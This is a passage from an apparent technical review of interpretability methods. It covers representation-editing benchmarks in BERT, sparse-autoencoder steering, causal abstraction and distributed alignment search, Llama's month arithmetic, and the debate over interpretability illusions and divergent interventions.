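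completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*),

where δ is total variation distance. For a property with two values, this is the difference between the probabilities that P and P* give to either value. If an edit is supposed to make the subject plural and the probe then gives "plural" 0.8, completeness is 0.8. When the aim is to remove number, the intended prediction is 0.5 for each value, and Canby and colleagues double δ so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. A prediction of 0.8 then scores only 0.4.

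They define *selectivity* as 1 minus the change in the probe's prediction for the other noun, where the change is measured as a fraction of the largest possible change. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low. An intervention that does nothing would have perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability would be zero.

Each method has a setting for strength. The table shows BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

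| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches number, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switches number, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switches number, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

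AlterRep comes from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), the study that moved verbs inside and outside relative clauses. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries. The three non-linear methods follow the gradient of a small neural network's loss, as the first Othello edits did.

The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. Stronger edits were generally more complete, but past some point they became less selective. Before any edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time. AlterRep brought this close to zero at most strengths. The non-linear methods could lower it as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they also changed the other noun's number more.

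Despite its low completeness, INLP may still meet Harding's ablate condition, which requires only some increase in the probe's uncertainty. INLP would score 0.33 if the checking probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83 on every sentence. That probability is far from 0.5, but it shows less certainty than one that began near 1. The low score may also reflect a weakness in the measurement, as Canby and colleagues note, because the checking probes had learned only from sentences with singular or plural subjects.

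The selectivity scores cover only one other property, the second noun's number. An edit could leave that unchanged and still disturb tense or sentence structure, so even AlterRep's score of 0.72 is only weak evidence of how nearly it meets the control condition in general.

### When one feature moves several concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked more properties at once. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then used sparse autoencoders to break activations in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B into features.

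Most features were informative about only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. This suggested that steering a feature would change its own concept and little else. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They then used a probe on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed.

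Steering usually moved the intended value, but it often moved values of other concepts too. Mueller and colleagues scored each feature by dividing its effect on the intended value by the sum of its effects on all values of the other three concepts. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models, autoencoders and training data, so the unintended effects together typically outweighed the intended one in every setting.

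The scores look worse than they are because the denominator adds up about eight effects, so a score of 0.25 still means that the effect on the intended value is about twice the average effect on the others. Some features were much more selective, with a best score of 1.29. The edits were also strong, and the sentences came from an artificial grammar.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether features disturb other concepts because they interact with one another. They steered two features together and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. However, effects can be additive without being selective. Suppose that one feature raises the log-odds of "past" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, and another raises the log-odds of "positive" by 3. Together they raise the log-odds of "positive" by 4, even though the first feature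 affects both tense and sentiment.

It is less clear whether these edits violated Harding's control condition, because that condition concerns the edited activation itself and Mueller and colleagues looked for side effects at the final layer. The edit may have changed several concepts immediately, or it may have changed one concept that later layers used to compute the others. For example, changing the represented genre to fantasy might also change the sentiment computed in later layers, because genre is evidence about sentiment. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to check probes for the other concepts right after the edit as well as at the final layer.

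### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often state stronger conclusions than their methods allow. They sort claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which they illustrate with a language model that refuses some requests.

| Level | Question | What an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
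| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this occasion |

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they consider, and which alternative explanations their evidence can't rule out.

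In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared wording with method in 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, assigned levels to 186 claims, and seven models then classified the claims independently. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% used language from a higher level than the method supported. In 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically because a paper relied on probing but concluded that a model "encodes" something. The models agreed only moderately (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowered the 53.5% figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

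The second and third levels are less distinct for neural networks than for most systems, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching alone can't support such a counterfactual, which also requires a model of how the underlying variables interact. For a change to a specified activation, the network seems to be that model. Their objection is stronger for claims about concepts. To know what a network would have done if it had represented a request as harmful, we first have to know which activation would have represented it that way, and Harding's probes are meant to solve that problem.

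In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also counted "represents" as a third-level word, so they automatically marked a claim as too strong if it used the word on the basis of patching or steering. On Harding's account, however, ablate and correct interventions are the right kind of evidence for a representation, although both belong to the second level. Some of the marked claims might therefore be justified, if the edits behind them were complete and selective enough.

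## Causal abstraction as a test of high-level causal claims

When researchers reverse a verb by editing BERT's activations, they test a claim about one variable. Causal abstraction tests a claim about several variables and how they combine, by comparing interventions on a network with matching interventions on a simpler algorithm. The algorithm also provides a model of how the underlying variables interact, which Joshi and colleagues think patching lacks.

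The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then add the third to their sum, or it might reach the total in some other way. The first algorithm computes an intermediate sum of 4 for the numbers 1, 3 and 5, and 9 for the numbers 4, 5 and 6. Replacing the 4 with the 9 would change the algorithm's total for 1, 3 and 5 from 9 to 14. To test whether the network works this way, we run it on 1, 3 and 5 and patch in the activation that we think carries the intermediate sum for 4, 5 and 6. If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that it uses such a sum. A patch that only carried over the total for 4, 5 and 6 would give 15.

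### Writing both systems as causal models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models. A causal model has variables and, for each variable, a *mechanism* that calculates its value from those of other variables. We run the model by starting with its inputs and calculating every other variable in turn. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms. In the simplest case, the new mechanism always gives the same value.

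Their main example is a task that psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the objects within each pair are related in the same way. The answer is yes for AABB, where both pairs match, and for ABCD, where neither does. It is no for ABCC, where only the second pair matches. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can solve this task with the help of symbols, while pigeons have not succeeded. Some researchers have argued that it requires a symbolic system and that neural networks would not generalise correctly.

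An obvious algorithm for the task has four inputs, two intermediate variables and an output:

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄], C = [B₁ = B₂].

The square brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. For ABCC, B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so C is 0, which means "no".

In a neural network, the variables are the inputs and the units (or neurons), whose values are the individual numbers in each activation. A unit's mechanism is typically a weighted sum of values from the layer below, followed by a simple non-linear function. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. To compare them, we need a function τ that translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and a function ω that translates an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm matches the network if

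τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard call τ and ω an *exact transformation* if both routes always lead to the same values.

If we changed only the inputs, this condition would cover only the two systems' normal behavior. Intervening on intermediate variables as well makes it stricter, because the network and the algorithm must also produce matching results when B₁ is set to a value that the inputs would not have given it.

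### A network we can check by hand

The simplest way to match a network to an algorithm is to sort the network's units into groups, one for each of the algorithm's variables, and give a rule for reading each variable's value from its group. If the result is an exact transformation, the algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that any such match amounts to ignoring some units, merging others into groups, and merging values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish.

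Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that solves the two-pairs task, which we can check with inputs of 0 or 1. It uses the function ReLU(n), which equals n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. Its first four units are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. Then p is 0 if the first pair's members are equal and 1 if they differ, and q is the same for the second pair. The next layer has four units with the values ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output gives these units weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The first two values add up to |p − q|, so the output is

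y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no. If p and q are both 0, y is 0. If both are 1, the expression in brackets is −1.98, so y is again 0. If exactly one is 1, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The network therefore answers correctly on all sixteen inputs.

To match the network to the algorithm, we group h₁ with h₂ and let B₁ be 1 if they are equal. We do the same with h₃ and h₄ for B₂. The units in the next layer have no counterpart in the algorithm.

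Now suppose the base input is (1, 0, 1, 1). The first pair differs and the second doesn't, so y = 0.01 and the answer is no. The source input is (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the second pair differs and the answer is also no. We copy h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base run. Both copied values are 0, so p becomes 0, q stays at 0, and the output changes to 0, which means yes. The algorithm also gives yes when we replace B₁ with its value on the source, because B₁ and B₂ are then equal. Since both original answers were no, the patch cannot have worked by copying the source's answer.

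According to the algorithm, some patches should not change the answer. If the source's first pair is (0, 1), then h₁ and h₂ change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the pair still counts as different. The answer stays the same, as predicted.

A wrong match can pass some of these tests, so exposing it takes swaps on different inputs. Suppose we thought h₁ alone corresponded to B₁. Copying only h₁ from (1, 1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 1, 1) would still change the answer to yes. But on the base input (0, 1, 1, 1), h₁ is already 0 and h₂ carries the difference, so copying h₁ changes nothing, and the network still answers no where the algorithm predicts yes.

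The match also depends on which inputs we consider. The algorithm describes the network exactly when the inputs are 0s and 1s, but not when they can be any numbers. For example, (200, 0, 1, 0) would give p = 200 and q = 1, and the output would be 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. The network's answer would be no, although both pairs differ.

### Re-describing the activations

Networks that learn from data rarely keep each variable in its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a minimal example of the difficulty. A network has to say whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It has two units,

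h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°,
h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°,

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. On (0, 1) the units are (−0.34, 0.94), which add up to 0.60, so the answer is no. On (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, so the answer is yes.

An algorithm for this task could store the inputs in two variables, V₁ and V₂, and check whether both are 1. If we replace V₁ on (0, 1) with its value on (1, 1), the algorithm answers yes. But if we patch h₁ in the same way, the units become (0.60, 0.94), which sum to only 1.54, and the network still answers no. We might conclude that the network doesn't use this algorithm.

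That would be a mistake, because the network has only rotated its two variables by 20 degrees. We can rotate them back by describing the same activation with new coordinates:

y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20°,
y₂ = h₂ cos 20° − h₁ sin 20°.

Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. Patching y₁ alone on the base input (0, 1) changes the coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Converting back to the original units gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs yes.

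Geiger, Harding and Icard call an invertible re-description of this kind a *translation*. It loses no information, unlike grouping, which merges values. They propose that a network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network's values with an alignment map from some permitted class and then group the translated variables to get a constructive abstraction.

The choice of permitted maps matters a great deal. Consider a circuit for the two-pairs task with intermediate variables D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first two objects are the same, but nothing later in the circuit uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. If we define B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = [D₁ = D₂], we can recover D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂, so this is a legitimate translation, and it turns the circuit into the original algorithm. However, to set B₁ to "different", we must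 not only set D₁ to 0 but also rewire D₂ to compute whether the last two objects differ.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but agree that citing the algorithm may explain little about how the circuit works. If the maps were unrestricted, nearly any network would match any algorithm that computes the same answers. Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps such as rotations, but this restriction could be too strict for some networks. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use an activation's direction to store a symbol and its magnitude to store the symbol's position, so a single direction can carry several positions at once.

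### Learning the rotation

In the example with two units, we could work out the rotation from the network's weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the rotation for a trained network from the effects of patching. Researchers choose an algorithm, one of its variables, and a layer where the network might encode that variable. They collect pairs of base and source inputs and use the algorithm to calculate what the output should be after each swap.

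DAS patches only part of an activation. Let h_b be the activation on the base input and h_s the activation on the source. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, so that Rᵀh lists the coordinates of h along them. The patched activation is

h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

This replaces the base's k coordinates with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. In the previous example, R would be the single direction (cos 20°, sin 20°). Training adjusts R, but not the network's weights, so that the patched network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

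A probe learns to predict a variable's value, whereas DAS learns the directions along which a swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Researchers originally had to find the right number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced *Boundless DAS*, which learns that number too.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's predicted output. If the base and source were always the same input, patching would change nothing and IIA would equal ordinary accuracy. When they differ, a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and a much lower IIA. For a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing gives an IIA of 0.5. Because IIA is an average, a score of 0.9 could mean occasional errors on all kinds of input or complete failure on one kind. A high score can also arise through spurious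 pathways, the subject of *Parasite Features* (2026).

### Three algorithms for one task

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the two-pairs task, using random vectors to stand for the objects. The networks answered perfectly, even for objects that had not appeared in training. The researchers then compared three algorithms. The first computes whether each pair matches, as in the definitions of B₁ and B₂. The second computes this only for the first pair and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in the final step. All three solve the task, so we can't use accuracy to determine which one describes the networks best.

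The table shows the best IIA they found for each algorithm. The last column gives the better result from two attempts to match the algorithm's variables to whole neurons in the first layer.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Whole neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
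| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The fit in layer 1 is perfect with a rotation, but without one we would have concluded that the networks do not compute whether each pair matches. The fit is much worse in later layers, probably because the networks have already begun to combine the two comparisons there. The one-comparison algorithm does almost as well as the two-comparison algorithm, but this doesn't count against the two-comparison algorithm, since ignoring B₂ reduces it to the one-comparison algorithm. The identity of the first object does no better than chance, so these results distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers.

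The perfect score is the best of three training runs, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured it on the same swaps they used to learn the rotation. Because a flexible enough search might find a match in any network, they also applied DAS to networks with random weights that performed at chance on the task. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The trained networks in the table had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer, so the flexibility of the search is unlikely to explain their scores.

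### A relation or a pair of words

A perfect IIA can still mislead about what an activation carries. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments".

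The proposed algorithm has two variables: whether the first word entails the second, and whether the sentences contain a negation. A negation reverses the relation between the words. At layer 9, DAS found 256 dimensions for each variable, with an IIA of 1.00. This suggests that BERT has computed the relation between the words by layer 9, for example that a taxi is a car, and that later layers only have to account for negation.

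They then trained a second rotation inside the dimensions for entailment, to test whether a smaller part of them carried the identity of the first word. It did, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The 256 dimensions apparently stored the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. Swapping all of these dimensions replaced both words, so the output changed just as it would have if the dimensions had stored the relation itself. In the networks for the two-pairs task, the same test never gave an IIA above 0.51. Those networks seem to store whether the objects match but not which objects they are.

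This test helps because it compares two hypotheses about the same dimensions. *PLOT* (2026) makes a related distinction between instructions for intervening on a variable and a rule for reading its value from the network's activations. DAS provides the instructions, but they don't determine whether an activation means "entails" or "taxi, car".

### Counting months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Wurgaft and colleagues had found that this model's activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, so the model might answer by moving six steps around a similar loop of months. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 into February.

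The model's errors suggest that it adds numbers rather than stepping around a loop of months. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, as in "three months after June", but it was right only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. Steps around a loop should be equally easy from any month, since a loop has no beginning or end.

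To find the relevant activations, Feucht and colleagues started from an algorithm with three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. Suppose the source is "three months after January" and the base is "one month after July", for which the model normally answers August. The algorithm predicts February if the source's starting month replaces the base's, October if the offset is replaced, and April if the answer is replaced.

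| Variable copied from the source | What the model should now compute | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | One month after January | February |
| Offset | Three months after July | October |
| Answer | The source's own answer | April |

If a patch changed August to some other month, we would know only that the patched state affects the answer. These predictions also specify which part of the question the state depends on, how the model combines it with the other part, and which month each pair of questions should produce. The offset provides an especially good test because October is not the answer to either original question, so the patch can't succeed by copying the source's answer. It also can't succeed by always favouring October, because a different starting month in the base requires a different answer.

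Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for each variable at the last word position. They trained it on 3,584 pairs of questions that the model answered correctly and tested it on 512 others. They did the same for weekdays, for times on a 24-hour clock, and for ordinary addition. The table shows IIA on the test pairs at layer 18.

| Task | Starting value (%) | Offset (%) | Answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
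| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

Each variable needed at most 16 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. The figures for the starting value and the offset come from just before the layer's MLP, the part that processes each word position separately, and the figures for the answer come from just after it. IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower after the MLP than before it, which suggests that the model combines the starting month and the offset there. In ordinary addition, swapping one number worked less well, perhaps because the model had already partly combined the two numbers before the MLP.

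### Is it 14 or February?

These results don't settle how the model gets from August to February. Both explanations involve a starting month, an offset and an answer, so they make the same predictions for all of these swaps. They differ on whether the state after the MLP represents 14 or February, and in a question about months either would lead to the answer "February". *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) identifies the general limitation that IIA uses only the algorithm's output and ignores its variables, their mechanisms and its causal graph.

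Feucht and colleagues got around this by patching from one task into another. They ran the model on "six months after August", then copied the relevant part of its layer-18 activation into an addition prompt such as "3 + 5 =". The model should then output 14 if the activation represents the sum of 8 (for August) and 6, but there is no reason to expect 14 if it represents February.

In over 60% of cases, the model's top output was either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14. It never output a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra hundred appears because sums of months never reach 100, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit.

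The patches also explained some of the model's mistakes. When the model had answered a question about months incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", patching from that question into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. The model had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Patching in the other direction also worked. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

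The evidence is weaker for weekdays. The sums fit only if Monday counts as 5, and a separate steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues admit that this is messy and that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Because they chose these numberings after seeing the results, the weekday patches are a less demanding test than the month patches.

The loop exists but seems to appear too late to explain the calculation. At the last word position, probes could not reliably find a loop until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had become patchable. This fits with Wurgaft and colleagues, who found their loop at layer 28.

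### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the parts of layer 18 that do the addition. They selected the 28 neurons in its MLP, about 0.2% of the total, whose outputs lay most within the dimensions DAS had found for the answer in the addition task. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set these neurons to zero, and when they instead set all the other neurons in the MLP to zero. For months, weekdays and hours, the table covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

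| Task | No ablation (%) | 28 neurons removed (%) | Only the 28 kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |

The same few neurons therefore matter for all four tasks, including weekdays. This evidence is partly independent of the patching results. Removing a neuron does not involve a learned rotation, but DAS helped select the neurons.

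The neurons' activity also fits the hypothesis that the model adds. Each neuron's response repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. These periods are natural for decimal arithmetic, whereas we would expect a period of 12 if the model were counting around a loop of months. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and setting just these two to zero made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring month.

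In another test, Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these repeating patterns in ordinary addition, then used the probes' directions to steer the model on the other tasks. Steering towards a sum of 6 should make the model answer "June", whatever the original question was. On average, this worked for the months task, but it failed for some questions, and they had to make the patterns ten times stronger than normal. They suggest that these patterns at layer 18 may not fully override the model's later computation.

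Feucht and colleagues did not determine how the later layers turn 14 into February. They also studied only one model and only questions about counting forward, so the model may use a different method for questions like "What is four months before July?"

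## Interventions that create the effect they report

When distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction with high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), patching that direction usually changes the network's output as predicted, but the network may not use the direction when nobody intervenes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can succeed by activating a path through the network that is normally inactive.

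### A three-unit network

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x.

The output is y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The unit h₁ carries the input but is *disconnected*, because its output weight is 0. The unit h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every input but any other value would change the output. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

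Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching h₁ gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching h₂ replaces 0 with 0, so the output also stays at 1.

Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The base's coordinate along v is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2, so patching along v adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

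This patch leaves h₃ at its old value. It takes the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and uses it to change h₂, which the network never does by itself. For every pair of inputs, the output is the same as when h₃ is patched, so IIA can't distinguish the two patches.

### The same effect in GPT-2

When GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John giving a drink to Mary, it must pick the name that appeared only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

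Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the names in two places at the last word: the 3,072 hidden units of the layer-8 MLP, and the full activation after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and tested on names and sentence templates that were not in the DAS training data.

The MLP converts its 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues could therefore split the learned direction into a disconnected part, which lies in the dimensions that have no effect, and a connected part. Every part of the full activation can affect something later, so for that case they counted a part as connected if three of the heads that copy the name could read it.

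The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. At 100%, the model would on average have no preference between the two names, and above 100% it would prefer the wrong one.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP, connected part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
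| MLP, all hidden units | −8 | 0.0 |
| Full activation, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Full activation, connected part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Full activation, all of it | 123.6 | 54.8 |

In the MLP, patching along the learned direction has a sizeable effect, but patching all the hidden units slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which can't influence the output by itself, also shrinks the direction's effect by more than two thirds. We would expect this if the disconnected part supplied the difference between the sentences and a nearly dormant part converted that difference into a change in the output. In the full activation, all three patches have similar effects.

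Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search in an MLP with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real MLP's output. They found a direction with an even larger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so whether such a direction exists apparently depends on where the MLP sits in the network, not on what it has learned.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but patching only the direction's connected part, or the whole MLP, had almost no effect. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP, works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. They showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention almost completely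 fails without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path, so its success is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers write to, and those directions can include dimensions that the later layers ignore. A direction that the network really uses can therefore have a large disconnected part too.

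Wu and colleagues use h₃ as their example. The output of the three-unit network depends only on the coordinate along (0, 2, 1), so the direction of h₃, which is (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching with only the connected part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. h₃ would therefore count as illusory even though the network uses it to produce its output.

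The figure of 20% depends on the length of the connected part, which is about 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling to length 1 removes the loss. Patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make the loss even greater. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish v from h₃ in this network, because the connected part of v also points along (0, 2, 1) and so also gives 5.

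There may be no fact for a test to find here. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that we can rotate the hidden space so that v becomes one of the new coordinates. In these coordinates, v carries the input to the output, a second coordinate varies but is disconnected from the output, and the third is always zero. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways at once.

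The case for an illusion is stronger in GPT-2. We could treat the MLP direction as the one the model uses only if we mixed the MLP's activations with those of other components. Makelov and colleagues object that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs, so mixing them would make explanations worse. They concede that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and cancel each other out. They find this unlikely, partly because the intervention works along some direction even in a random MLP, and partly because, by their argument, every MLP between two components that communicate should have such a direction. It would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the task.

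Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a large reduction in preference can be trivial, because if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. That is true, but GPT-2 starts out favouring the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction lowers this to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so one component that removes half the preference is significant.

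The criticism of the experiment on facts is more damaging. DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions might do that. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the original paper, says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply.

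Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a patch should show. Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm with perfect IIA a faithful explanation of the network under the interventions performed, and a dormant path a discovery about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues want to know which path carries the information in an ordinary run. If "use" means that the network's own later computation depends on the information, the ordinary run is what matters, and a patch that works through a dormant path doesn't show use.

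### Activations that no input produces

In the three-unit network, patching along v set h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues show that interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which they call *divergence* (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, 2025).

Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. If we copy the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that if we patch coordinates between enough pairs of points, we will eventually get a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. They also tested adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations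 with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and Boundless DAS. With all three methods, the altered activations differed more from the natural ones than natural samples differed from each other.

Whether this divergence matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change what the layer computes. Divergence can also be harmless in a coordinate that affects the output. Suppose a coordinate is 3 in long sentences and 1 in short ones, and later layers respond only to whether it is positive. Patching its value from a short sentence into a long one creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the later layers respond as before.

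Grant and colleagues call divergence *pernicious* when it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't reveal. In one of their examples, an activation with four coordinates feeds into three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

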